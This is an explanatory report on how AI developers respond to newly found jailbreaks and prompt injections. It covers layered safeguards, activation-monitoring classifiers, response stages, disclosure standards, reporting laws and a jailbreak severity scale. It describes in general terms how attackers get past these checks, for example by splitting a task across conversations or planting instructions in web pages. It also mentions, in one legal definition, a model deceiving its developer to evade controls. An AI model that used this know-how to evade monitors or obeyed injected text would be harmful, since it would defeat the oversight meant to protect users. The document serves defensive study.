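# Incident response for deployed language models after a new exploit surfaces

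## What an exploit of a deployed model is, and what its developer can change

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. The company that trains the model, its developer, usually deploys it as a chat product and through an API, which lets other companies' software send it requests. Before release, the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a biological weapon, and adds checks outside the model. Both the training and the checks are safeguards. An exploit is a repeatable way to make the deployed model do what its developer meant to block. The best-known exploits are jailbreaks, which work through what the user writes to the model. An early one, the "Do Anything Now" prompt, was a passage that users added to questions ChatGPT would otherwise have refused.

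Developers do not expect to eliminate exploits. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in its statement *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that a model learns from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse, and that better examples make the boundary between the two more precise but not exact everywhere. So a developer needs a plan for responding to new exploits, and the plan depends on which parts of the system the developer can change and how quickly.

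### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write software for breaking into a company's servers. Several layers may act on the request. Developers arrange these layers differently, and some run at the same time.

OpenAI varies some of its safeguards by account. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes programmes that let vetted security specialists and life-science organisations make some requests the company blocks for everyone else. OpenAI can also apply a stricter refusal boundary to riskier accounts, or suspend or ban them. Firms that build products on the API can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole product.

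The developer can also change the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 compares the model with and without the system prompt from the company's own chat site, in both cases without the classifiers that normally surround it. With the prompt, the share of harmless responses to plainly harmful requests in seven languages rose from 94.67% to 99.53%. Refusals of harmless requests rose slightly, from none to 0.34%. But API customers write their own system prompts, so an edit to the chat site's instructions does not protect them.

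A classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that blocks some requests or answers, then reads the request. For cybersecurity, Anthropic uses two stages. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, and escalates whatever looks related to hacking. A trained language model then examines the escalated traffic, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. Screening with the probe first presumably saves compute, since the language model takes more to run. A block doesn't always lead to a refusal. On most interfaces, a flagged request to Fable 5.1 goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, which is called fallback.

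If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it, because training has built refusals into its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Developers strengthen these refusals by adversarial training, which means retraining the model on attacks, and the gains can be large. On a fixed set of attack prompts about high-risk biology, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and the newer GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. The company had built the prompts to defeat its earlier models, so the low figure doesn't show how often Sol refuses such requests in ordinary use, but half of the prompts came from an attacking system that was not used in Astra's training. The improvement came from releasing a new model, not from patching the old one.

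For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs classifiers that monitor Astra's activations while it generates an answer. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen and does another check, which either blocks the answer or lets it resume. OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models, so changing the weights may mean retraining the classifiers too.

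The last layer is a review of records after the conversation. OpenAI sends accounts that pass certain risk thresholds to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a person. This is too late to stop the first harmful answer, but it can catch a pattern across many conversations that each looked acceptable alone.

OpenAI doesn't say how long it takes to change each of its layers, and most of the estimates in the table are inferred from the kind of work involved. A few dates are available for classifiers and the rules around them. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, records a change in one safeguard's behavior two days after the model's release in June 2026. Retraining a classifier takes longer. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), making the model's biology classifier less blunt took several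 weeks, in which staff rewrote its rules, consulted experts, made new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and verified the result. That work was planned, whereas under pressure in June the company produced a classifier against one reported jailbreak within three weeks of the model's release.

| Layer | What the developer can alter | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Suspend an account, tighten its settings, close a feature to everyone | Minutes |
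| System prompt | Add or reword instructions | Minutes to write, hours to test |
| Input and output classifiers | Move the threshold for blocking | Minutes to hours |
| Input and output classifiers | Retrain on new examples | Days to weeks |
| Model weights | Retrain, then repeat the safety tests | Weeks or longer |
| Review of logs | Search past conversations for signs of the exploit | Hours to days |

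### Jailbreaks, and what resembles them

Jailbreaks differ most in how many blocked requests they unlock. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a whole class of them, while a narrow one unlocks only one or a few. This affects how much an attacker gains. OpenAI expects that harming someone with biological knowledge would take repeated, tailored help over many steps, and a jailbreak that works on a single question does not provide that.

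A successful jailbreak may not unlock anything dangerous, because some of the requests that classifiers block are probably harmless. Anthropic blocks these requests deliberately, as a safety margin that makes it harder for harmful requests to get through. Some jailbreaks only unlock requests within this margin. A wider margin causes more false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all questions about biology because of its safety margin.

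The usual measure of an exploit is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the blocked content. This rate means little without a baseline. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test from an industry consortium, the models gave unsafe answers to 18.65% of prompts under attack and to 11.08% of the same kind of prompts without an attack. The jailbreaks account for the difference of 7.57 percentage points. An earlier release of the benchmark found a gap of 19.8 points, but the v1.0 paper warns against reading the drop as progress, because the models, prompts, attacks and graders had all changed. Three models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it.

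Attackers can also succeed by persisting. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 63% for p = 1% and n = 100. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures. OpenAI therefore also tests with attackers that adapt over a conversation, and counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed.

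In prompt injection, by contrast, the hostile text reaches the model through a web page or a file. For example, a user asks an AI agent to summarise a page that contains an instruction to send the user's documents elsewhere. (OpenAI calls this the "indirect" form and uses "direct" prompt injection for users who try to override the system's instructions themselves.) On OpenAI's own test of indirect attacks, successful defences rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell from 377 to 21 in every ten thousand. The user is typically the victim, so suspending the account punishes the wrong person. The developer has to look at what outside text the agent reads and what the agent may do without asking.

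A person can misuse a model without an exploit by splitting a harmful task into parts that each look innocent and spreading them over several conversations, accounts or products. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours trying to get attack code for known software flaws out of Fable 5.1 and reported eleven possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers had asked only for things the company permits, such as a repair and a test of that repair, and had never shown the model the target or the goal. When they did state the goal, the safeguards blocked the request. Six of the ten sessions produced no working attack code, and in the other four the testers produced it only with the help of a second, weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could achieve comparable results unaided, which would make the danger small. A developer has no single prompt to block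 in such cases, but it can change its policy on what it permits or look for the pattern across conversations.

### The stages of a response

CNAS proposes a standing process for the US government to handle jailbreaks, and OpenAI and Anthropic each describe parts of their own processes. Together they suggest a sequence that begins with a report, which may come from a paid tester, a business partner, a public post or the developer's own monitoring. Anthropic takes reports on Fable 5 from security researchers through HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws.

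Staff then try to reproduce the exploit and variants of it. This begins triage, in which the developer confirms the report, judges how severe it is and decides how fast to act. OpenAI asks its testers for the full record of an attack so that staff can reproduce it. Some claims are disputed. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic denied that one hacker's screenshots of Fable 5 showed a jailbreak of its safety systems. CNAS proposes also trying the exploit on other companies' models at this stage. If a weaker model gives the same help freely, the exploit has added little to what an attacker could already do.

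Containment is a quick measure that limits harm until a lasting fix is ready, which generally means a retrained classifier or a retrained model. The developer might suspend the accounts involved, lower a classifier's threshold so that it blocks more, or send a whole category of requests to a weaker model. The most drastic step is to take the model offline, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026 after a US government order. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

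After a fix, the developer needs to retest the model to confirm that the reported prompt and variants of the exploit now fail, that older exploits still fail, and that harmless requests still get answers. Engineers call the return of an old fault a regression, and use the same word for a loss of quality caused by a fix. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and found no material regressions, but its search for new techniques found more jailbreaks, which it then had to address.

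Notification covers everyone else who has to act or deserves to know: the person who reported the exploit, other developers with the same weakness, governments, and users. Anthropic has committed to telling the US government about significant jailbreaks and to providing the new safeguards for independent testing. Finally, the developer reviews why the safeguards missed the exploit and what slowed the response. In practice the stages overlap. A developer that sees serious harm under way may contain the exploit first and reproduce it afterwards, and a government may learn of the exploit before the developer has finished triage or even heard of it.

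### What open weights take away

Nearly all of this assumes that the developer runs the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall or change the copies.

The Claude models are not open-weight, but they give an idea of how much protection an open-weight release removes. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, to vetted customers. With safeguards off, the shared model produced complete attack code in 222 of 410 runs of ExploitBench, a test built on known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Anthropic gives no separate score for Fable 5.1 because its classifiers fired consistently across the cybersecurity tests, so it performed almost the same as Opus 4.8, the model it falls back to. In this domain, most of the difference came from outside the weights.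 Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the safeguards trained into its weights. The developer may publish a classifier to go with it, but whoever runs the copy decides whether to use it.

When a model's weights are public, the developer can still take reports, reproduce the exploit and triage it, and outsiders can help more easily because they have the same model. But the developer can contain the exploit only on its own hosted service and at hosting companies willing to cooperate. It cannot suspend accounts or search logs on private copies. A lasting fix requires a new version, which protects only those who install it, and anyone who wants to use the exploit can keep running the old one. Much of the response therefore depends on notification. Public weights also help attackers, since, as CNAS points out, closed models had been hard to jailbreak partly because outsiders could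 not see the internal parameters and tailor attacks to them.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Written standards describe the steps organisations have agreed to take, mostly for flaws in ordinary software, but do not show that those steps work for a language model. Severity scales list what a developer should weigh, which is useful even where nobody has yet checked whether two people would give the same jailbreak the same score. Laboratory experiments are the best source on the effect of a particular fix because researchers can change one thing and keep the rest the same, though they also choose which attacks to test. Paid attack trials test a real system against motivated people, but if nobody succeeds, the trial shows only that those people could not break the system in the time they had.

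Records of live systems show how exploits spread and how long they last outside the laboratory, but they omit anything nobody noticed. Surveys of disclosure policies count what developers promise to do. Only case reports follow a response from the first message to the final repair when real users are affected, and their main source is often the company whose safeguards failed.

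## Written standards: how far the handling of software vulnerabilities carries over

Computer security organisations had written procedures for reporting, triaging, containing and fixing new flaws long before chatbots existed. Most of their advice on running a response applies to a jailbreak almost unchanged. Advice that relies on finding the cause of a flaw and removing it fits badly.

### How software security handles a new flaw

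If a researcher discovers that a company's file-sharing program lets strangers open private files, two international standards, written for use together, set out what the company should do. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2020), usually known as 29147, covers the company's dealings with outsiders. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability handling processes* (2019), number 30111, covers the work inside the company and divides it into six phases: preparation, receipt, verification, remediation development, release and post-release.

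To prepare for reports, the company decides who is responsible at each stage, sets a target schedule for fixes and takes steps to keep details from leaking before a fix exists. It also sets up a response team with a single address for reports. When the researcher writes in, the team acknowledges the report and passes it to the engineers responsible for the program, telling only those who need to know. The team should also watch mailing lists, forums and social media, where news of an unreported flaw may appear.

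The engineers then verify the flaw and look for its root cause, perhaps a missing permission check. They write a remediation, a change that removes or mitigates the flaw, usually a patch. The company releases it with an advisory for users that lists the affected products and how to fix them. If several companies' products share the flaw, a coordinator may bring the companies together and arrange an embargo, a period in which everyone involved keeps the flaw secret while the companies prepare fixes.

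The flaw usually also gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue, or CVE, which the US non-profit MITRE maintains. The shared number lets the vendor, its customers and the makers of security tools be sure they are discussing the same flaw. It is not a measure of urgency, as speakers stressed at a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July. This limitation matters more as the catalogue grows. The catalogue gained 48,171 entries in 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports one analyst's forecast of 70,135 for 2026.

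If somebody has already used the flaw to read private files, the company also has an incident to deal with. The main US guidance is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It replaced a 2012 guide that described a cycle of preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review that fed into the next round of preparation. At that time, teams usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so NIST wants lessons passed on as soon as someone learns them, and it has made incident response part of all an organisation's security work.

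The steps are still recognisable. In triage, staff rank incidents by risk instead of taking them in order of arrival. They reconstruct what happened and examine systems that nobody has reported as affected, since the attack may continue there unnoticed. After containment, they remove the attacker's ways in (eradication), restore normal service (recovery) and monitor whether the repair has worked. Sometimes a team lets the attacker carry on inside a sealed-off system to learn more. NIST warns that this can be dangerous and advises talking to lawyers first.

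Two of these habits are especially useful against a jailbreak. The first is examining systems that have not been reported as affected, which here means searching the logs for other accounts that used the same technique. The second is considering how long each containment measure will last, which NIST also suggests. An emergency workaround might expire within hours and a temporary one within two weeks. If staff lower a classifier's threshold in an emergency, it blocks more harmless requests until they raise it again, and without an expiry date the change could easily become permanent.

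NIST deliberately keeps its incident response guidance general because it judged that the details vary too much, and change too often, for one fixed publication. The guidance therefore doesn't include repair instructions for particular systems, whether a developer's classifier or a bank's database.

### Whether a jailbreak counts as a flaw

ISO/IEC 29147 defines a vulnerability as behaviour of a product or service that violates "an implicit or explicit security policy". A jailbreak fits this definition if the developer's rules on what the model should refuse count as a security policy. NIST takes its definition of an incident from a 2014 US law. That definition covers threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, as well as violations of acceptable use policies. Under this definition, a user who gets a chatbot to write malware may have caused an incident without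 breaking into anything.

The CVE catalogue has a narrower test. According to the chipmaker NVIDIA, a flaw qualifies only if it is a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA argues that individual models should usually not get CVE numbers, because the real vulnerabilities are in the software around them. The CVE Program's AI working group also found that most problems arise in applications of AI models and not in the models themselves, according to the *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*. Even specialists find it hard to define an AI-related vulnerability. When the group surveyed opinion on the question, it got "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Program, 2025).

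OpenAI issues CVE numbers for its own products, but its *CVE assignment policy* (2025) excludes jailbreaks, which the company asks people to report through other channels. Among AI vendors more widely, *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) puts acceptance of jailbreak reports at 27%, compared with 71% for prompt injection.

The handling of software vulnerabilities carries over better to prompt injection than to jailbreaks, because prompt injection flaws are often found in ordinary software. An entry republished by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-incident centre, describes one in GitLab, a platform for storing and building code. The flaw affects every version from 16.0 up to 17.6.5, and early releases of 17.7 and 17.8. A company that runs GitLab on its own servers can look up its version and upgrade. When a jailbreak affects a hosted chatbot, customers have no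 version range to check and nothing to upgrade.

The CVE Program is still bringing AI companies in through its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a six-month trial in which they number the flaws that their models find in other people's software. If the supplier isn't a numbering authority, the AI company may publish an entry after 72 hours unless someone else has done so. This doesn't give jailbreaks public names, so two developers who want to compare findings on one have to describe it to each other, which means sharing some of the details they would rather protect.

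### Plans written for AI

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, was the fullest early attempt to adapt incident response to deployed models. It covers what a developer should do if a model turns out to be dangerous after release. Its four-stage plan is based on NIST's 2012 guide.

During preparation, the developer works out which threats to expect and decides what evidence would trigger a response. One proposed trigger is clear evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer would then hold an emergency meeting and decide to move everyone except safety-critical customers to an older model. The plan should also settle who may act, so that hours aren't lost waiting for senior staff to wake up. In one invented scenario, a model starts misbehaving at 1 a.m., and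 by 5 a.m. the head of the night shift shuts it down, as the plan permits, while the chief executive is asleep.

In the second stage, monitoring and analysis, the developer collects signals from logs, user reports, news and outside testers, and staff sort real incidents from false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues worry about alert fatigue, in which staff who see too many false alarms stop treating any alarm as urgent. They suggest responding to weak evidence with mild measures, such as filtering outputs, and reserving shutdown for strong evidence.

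Execution, the third stage, means alerting governments and other companies, judging severity, and applying one or more "deployment corrections", the restrictions the paper is named after. The table lists the five kinds and adds what each could do against a jailbreak.

| Correction | Examples | Against a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block accounts, or keep access only for an approved list | Works well when the attackers are few and identifiable |
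| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Slows trial and error, but one harmful answer may be enough |
| Restrict capabilities or features | Filter outputs, shorten the text a model can take in, close fine-tuning | Can be aimed at the exploit itself |
| Restrict uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, cut off tools such as web browsing | Limits what a jailbroken agent can do |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model, and perhaps earlier versions | Stops the exploit along with all legitimate use |

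O'Brien and colleagues use the pathogen example to separate containment from remediation, the slower work of repairing the model itself. Disabling the user's account contains the incident unless the user has already shared the design. Even then, restricting access can still stop other people from doing the same thing while the developer works on the model.

The fourth stage, recovery and follow-up, covers restoring service, telling customers and finding out why earlier checks missed the problem. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many products relied on either, but shutting down a widely used model can break other companies' services. The paper therefore recommends agreeing on fallbacks beforehand and writing contracts so that a promise of uninterrupted service doesn't push the developer into restoring a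 dangerous model.

The plan excludes open-weight models, and its evidence consists of analogies with other industries and three hypothetical scenarios. It therefore shows what a careful plan would contain, but not whether such a plan works. A year later, according to an article in Tech Policy Press (2024), the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI still lacked clear, detailed plans for incidents after release. Anthropic had promised procedures for severe jailbreaks but gave no details. It has since made more specific commitments for Fable 5, to deploy first measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak's severity.

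The *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025 by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI security incidents. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, extended NIST's approach to attacks such as prompt injection and poisoned data in its *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025). Both guides are mainly about defending AI systems from intruders, so they are more useful to a company whose agent has read a hostile web page than to a developer whose model is giving a customer instructions it should have refused.

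Europe now also has a formal standard, ETSI EN 304 223, which the European Telecommunications Standards Institute published in late 2025. It isn't itself a legal requirement. According to *Europe's New AI Security Standard* (Woolslayer, 2026), organisations must publish a policy for receiving vulnerability reports. Developers should supply patches where possible, have contingency plans for models that they cannot easily update, and treat a major update as a new release and test it again. Woolslayer works for HackerOne, which sells the testing that the standard encourages. The clause on contingency plans departs from software practice because it covers flaws for which there will be no patch.

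### Where the transfer holds and where it breaks

Every other step in the ISO/IEC process depends on reproducing the flaw. An ordinary program usually fails the same way each time it receives the same input. But a language model's output is partly random, so the same jailbreak may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that a report about a machine-learning model therefore has to meet a statistical threshold.

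The practice of reproducing a reported vulnerability carries over well to language models if staff use the reporter's settings, including the exact model version and system prompt, and make enough attempts. Suppose a jailbreak works one time in ten and attempts are independent. Staff who try it ten times have a 0.9¹⁰ chance, about 35%, of seeing ten refusals and wrongly dismissing the report. They need 29 attempts to bring that risk below 5%. Testing a fix also takes many attempts. If the exploit fails n times in a row, staff can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below roughly 3/n, so showing that it is under 1% takes about 300 consecutive failures.

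Root causes carry over less well. An engineer can point to the line of code with the missing permission check, but no single line makes a model comply with a harmful request. CIRCL's copy of the *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a public list of software weakness types, is also vague on this point. Its entry on prompt injection says that for jailbreaking "the root cause might be a different weakness". Developers can often still work out why a safeguard missed the exploit. For example, a classifier may have been trained on few examples in a particular language or format. Knowing this is enough to start a repair, even if nobody can explain why the underlying model complied.

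Because the root cause of a jailbreak is unknown, it is hard to know how much a repair has fixed. In ordinary software, adding a missing permission check to a file blocks every unauthorized request for it, however the request is phrased. Retraining a classifier on a jailbreak stops that jailbreak and some of its variants, but finding out which ones requires testing them. ISO/IEC's definition of remediation covers such partial repairs, since it includes changes that only mitigate a flaw. The software practice of marking a flaw as fixed and moving on doesn't carry over. For a jailbreak, it is safer to keep the case open, rerun the exploit after each change to the system, and resume work when a new variant gets through.

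When many products contain the same faulty software library, its maintainers can fix it once and everyone else can install the new version. A jailbreak may work on models from several companies that share no code, so each company has to make its own fix. Coordinated disclosure still makes sense, but O'Brien and colleagues note that software vendors mostly use it to tell their customers about flaws and fixes, whereas AI developers would be explaining their defences to competitors. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that developers will need outside incentives, such as regulation, to do this. Responsibility can also be unclear within one product. A shop whose chatbot runs on another company's model writes the system prompt and chooses the tools, but the model's developer trains the refusals, so their contract should specify which of them investigates a jailbreak.

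The last difference is who applies the fix. A software patch protects only those who install it, and attackers often study a new patch to attack machines that lack it. The developer of a hosted model can protect every customer at once, which removes one reason for publishing an advisory. OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers to problems in software it distributes, where users may have to act, but not to problems on its own servers. But customers of a hosted model cannot refuse a fix or test it before it arrives. If a stricter classifier starts blocking a hospital's harmless questions, the hospital may find out only when its software stops working. So the customer notice that NIST recommends is still worth sending, though its purpose is now to tell customers what has changed for them and how to report a false positive. Users of open-weight models, like users of ordinary software, can still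 refuse a fix.

### The argument that adaptation will fail

Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2025) think in *Position: Mind the Gap* that these differences require more than adjustments to existing reporting methods. They claim that applying those methods to AI security is "doomed to fail".

A CVE entry announces that a particular product has a weakness. Bieringer and colleagues argue that this is barely news for AI, because the known kinds of attack work against almost any model, and that defenders lack knowledge of which attacks people are really using. They also argue that a process in which engineers, lawyers and press officers discuss each case would soon be overwhelmed, because an attack on a model can take a new form with each query and researchers already have dozens or hundreds of ways to generate such queries. Embargoes are meant to give the vendor time to produce a fix, so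 in their view they lose their purpose for the many attacks on AI that have no dependable fix.

Outsiders also can't confirm a flaw without access to the model, which the company wants to keep secret. Reporting schemes designed for AI accidents don't supply the missing evidence. A widely used international template has 29 fields, covering matters such as who suffered harm, but none covers the attacker or the weakness.

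The proposal would replace the old system with an independent body that collects machine-readable reports and keeps sensitive details private. A company that couldn't reveal its model might demonstrate the flaw on a public one. Companies would also pool harmful prompts and release them in batches, which would spread the cost and give developers time to prepare.

The criticism of catalogues and embargoes is the strongest part of this argument. OpenAI's CVE policy supports it by excluding jailbreaks, even though the company belongs to the programme. The prediction of high volume is less certain. The authors concede that conventional security incidents are still more common in practice. Participants at the CVE Program's forum in July 2026 did complain of a flood of reports, but these came from AI tools finding flaws in ordinary software, and many were duplicates or false alarms.

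Reporting is only one part of incident response. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), from the same institute as O'Brien and colleagues, borrows the parts of security practice that control access: logging, monitoring, agreed thresholds, and restrictions on users or features. A developer can use these before finding the root cause or a permanent fix, for example by suspending an account or switching off a feature. The standards also leave room for change. ISO/IEC 29147 states that no single fixed process could suit every disclosure and that vendors should adapt much of its guidance.

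Bieringer and colleagues themselves borrow heavily from software security. Their independent body resembles existing centres for sharing threat information, and their proposed list of a model's components copies one that software companies already use. Batches would suit minor jailbreaks, which are numerous and can wait. For a universal jailbreak already in use, a developer needs to warn others within hours, and the older system of direct contact between security teams does this well. So "doomed" seems right for a catalogue of permanent flaws with a patch for each, but it is much too strong for the rest of incident response.

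### What the law requires a developer to report

A serious jailbreak doesn't usually trigger a legal reporting deadline by itself, because the AI laws that set such deadlines define an incident mainly by the harm done. Bieringer and colleagues criticize the EU's AI Act for basing incident reporting on impact rather than security origins. The American laws have similar gaps.

| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline |
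|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A serious incident: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
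| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, from January 2027 |

The AI Act's reporting duty for models applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. The Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show compliance with the Act. An incident counts under the Act if it leads to harm "directly or indirectly", so a jailbreak that helps someone poison a neighbour could qualify even though a person did the poisoning.

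California's definition is harder to meet. A critical safety incident under SB 53 is one of four things: someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights, causing death or injury; a "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm; the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury; or a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A jailbreak involves no access to the weights, and any deception is by the user rather than the model. That leaves catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. New York's legislators largely followed California's text when they revised the RAISE Act, so its shorter deadline probably applies to a similarly small set of events.

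Suppose a universal jailbreak for hacking requests appears on a public forum on Monday and the developer reproduces it on Tuesday. If nobody has been harmed, none of the four rules in the table requires an incident report. On Wednesday, the developer learns that a criminal used the jailbreak to knock out part of a European power grid. If the disruption is serious and irreversible, a developer that has signed the Code has two days to report it. The same attack in California might never have to be reported under SB 53 unless the damage was enormous.

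Other laws may apply before these do. If an exploit makes a model reveal people's personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation can require a report to the regulator within 72 hours. The United States has CIRCIA, a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, with deadlines of 24 to 72 hours. A Tech Policy Press article argued that this law would require an AI company to report an attack in which it knew its model was involved. That is doubtful because, by the article's account, the duty falls on the operators of the infrastructure, and an AI company may not be one.

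SB 53 does apply to jailbreaks indirectly, because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer commits in its framework to a particular response to severe jailbreaks, failing to carry out that response may break the law, even when the jailbreak itself was never a reportable incident. Developers' own commitments may therefore bind them sooner than the statutory deadlines do. Anthropic has already promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks, which goes beyond what it must report under California's definition of an incident.

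## Severity scales: deciding how urgent a jailbreak is

After staff reproduce a jailbreak, they have to decide how quickly to act, how many harmless requests they are willing to block in the meantime, and whom to tell. A developer that treats every report as an emergency wears out its staff and customers, but one that treats every report as routine may leave a dangerous jailbreak open over a weekend. A severity scale gives staff shared criteria for these decisions, so that the same jailbreak gets a similar response whoever is on duty.

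### Why a success rate is not enough

Suppose one jailbreak works nine times in ten, but only gets the model to repeat a hacking tutorial that anyone can find online. Another works one time in fifty, but gets the model to find an unknown flaw in software that runs on millions of servers. The second is far more urgent despite its lower success rate, because an attacker can keep trying and may need only one success.

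The rate also depends on what counts as a success. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) reports a 22.6% success rate across 3,312 test cases on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with each answer counted as either a success or a failure. The paper considers this an underestimate because it misses answers that leaked part of the blocked information, and an attacker may be able to piece several such answers together.

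### The score for software flaws

Software companies usually describe severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. It gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10, where 9 or more is critical. The base score reflects how hard the flaw is to exploit (for example, whether the attacker needs a password) and how much it can damage the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information.

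Resilient Cyber's security newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that the CVSS base score ignores whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers can reach the affected machine, and how much the business depends on that machine. Two other systems fill some of these gaps. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization is a decision tree that gives an action instead of a number, and CISA has adopted it in place of CVSS-based repair rules. The article also cites research in which choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing them at random. A jailbreak score is likely to have the same weakness if a developer uses it alone.

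### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic began drafting a comparable scale after a dispute with the US government in June 2026 over how serious one jailbreak of Fable 5 was. It wrote the draft with partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected companies less restricted models for defensive security work, and published it in July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, which are CJS-0 (information only), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

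A jailbreak is scored on four axes. The table combines Anthropic's descriptions with the point ranges and some of the examples that the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *Anthropic造了套AI越狱「刑法」！你的请求，四种死法* (2026).

| Axis | What it measures | Points | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0–4 | Weaker models or other available tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
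| Breadth | How many distinct offensive tasks it works on | 0–2 | A single software flaw | Several kinds of task, such as finding flaws and writing malware |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | 0–2 | Extensive manual adjustment | A single prompt |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | 0–2 | Months of specialist work, or a secret that a trusted reporter keeps | Public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

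Discoverability also has a middle level for techniques that a standard red-team effort would find (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

Capability gain measures how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's hacking ability, while ease of weaponization measures how little skill with language models the attacker needs to use it. A jailbreak that takes weeks of skilled prompting but lets experienced hackers do something they couldn't do before would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable output lowers capability gain. If the model suggests twenty flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs a hacking expert to identify those two.

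If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Otherwise the scorer adds the points, up to a maximum of ten, and a table in the draft converts the total into a level. 新智元 doesn't report the cutoffs between levels.

Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic in spirit. If each extra point multiplies the risk by the same amount, adding points is equivalent to multiplying risks, which makes sense because harm depends on a combination of factors. This is also why zero capability gain needs its own rule, because a jailbreak that adds nothing should get a risk of zero, and a sum would never produce that if the other scores were high.

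The weights can still give odd results. A public, broad, single-prompt jailbreak with a capability gain of only 1 scores 7 points. A secret, narrow and laborious jailbreak with the maximum capability gain scores 4, even though it might expose a flaw in software that hospitals and banks rely on.

Anthropic deals with such cases by treating the computed level as a floor. Reviewers may raise it but may not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it, and allows others:

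- A particular output is dangerous enough to demand a response by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- No fix is available soon because the jailbreak exploits a basic capability of the model.
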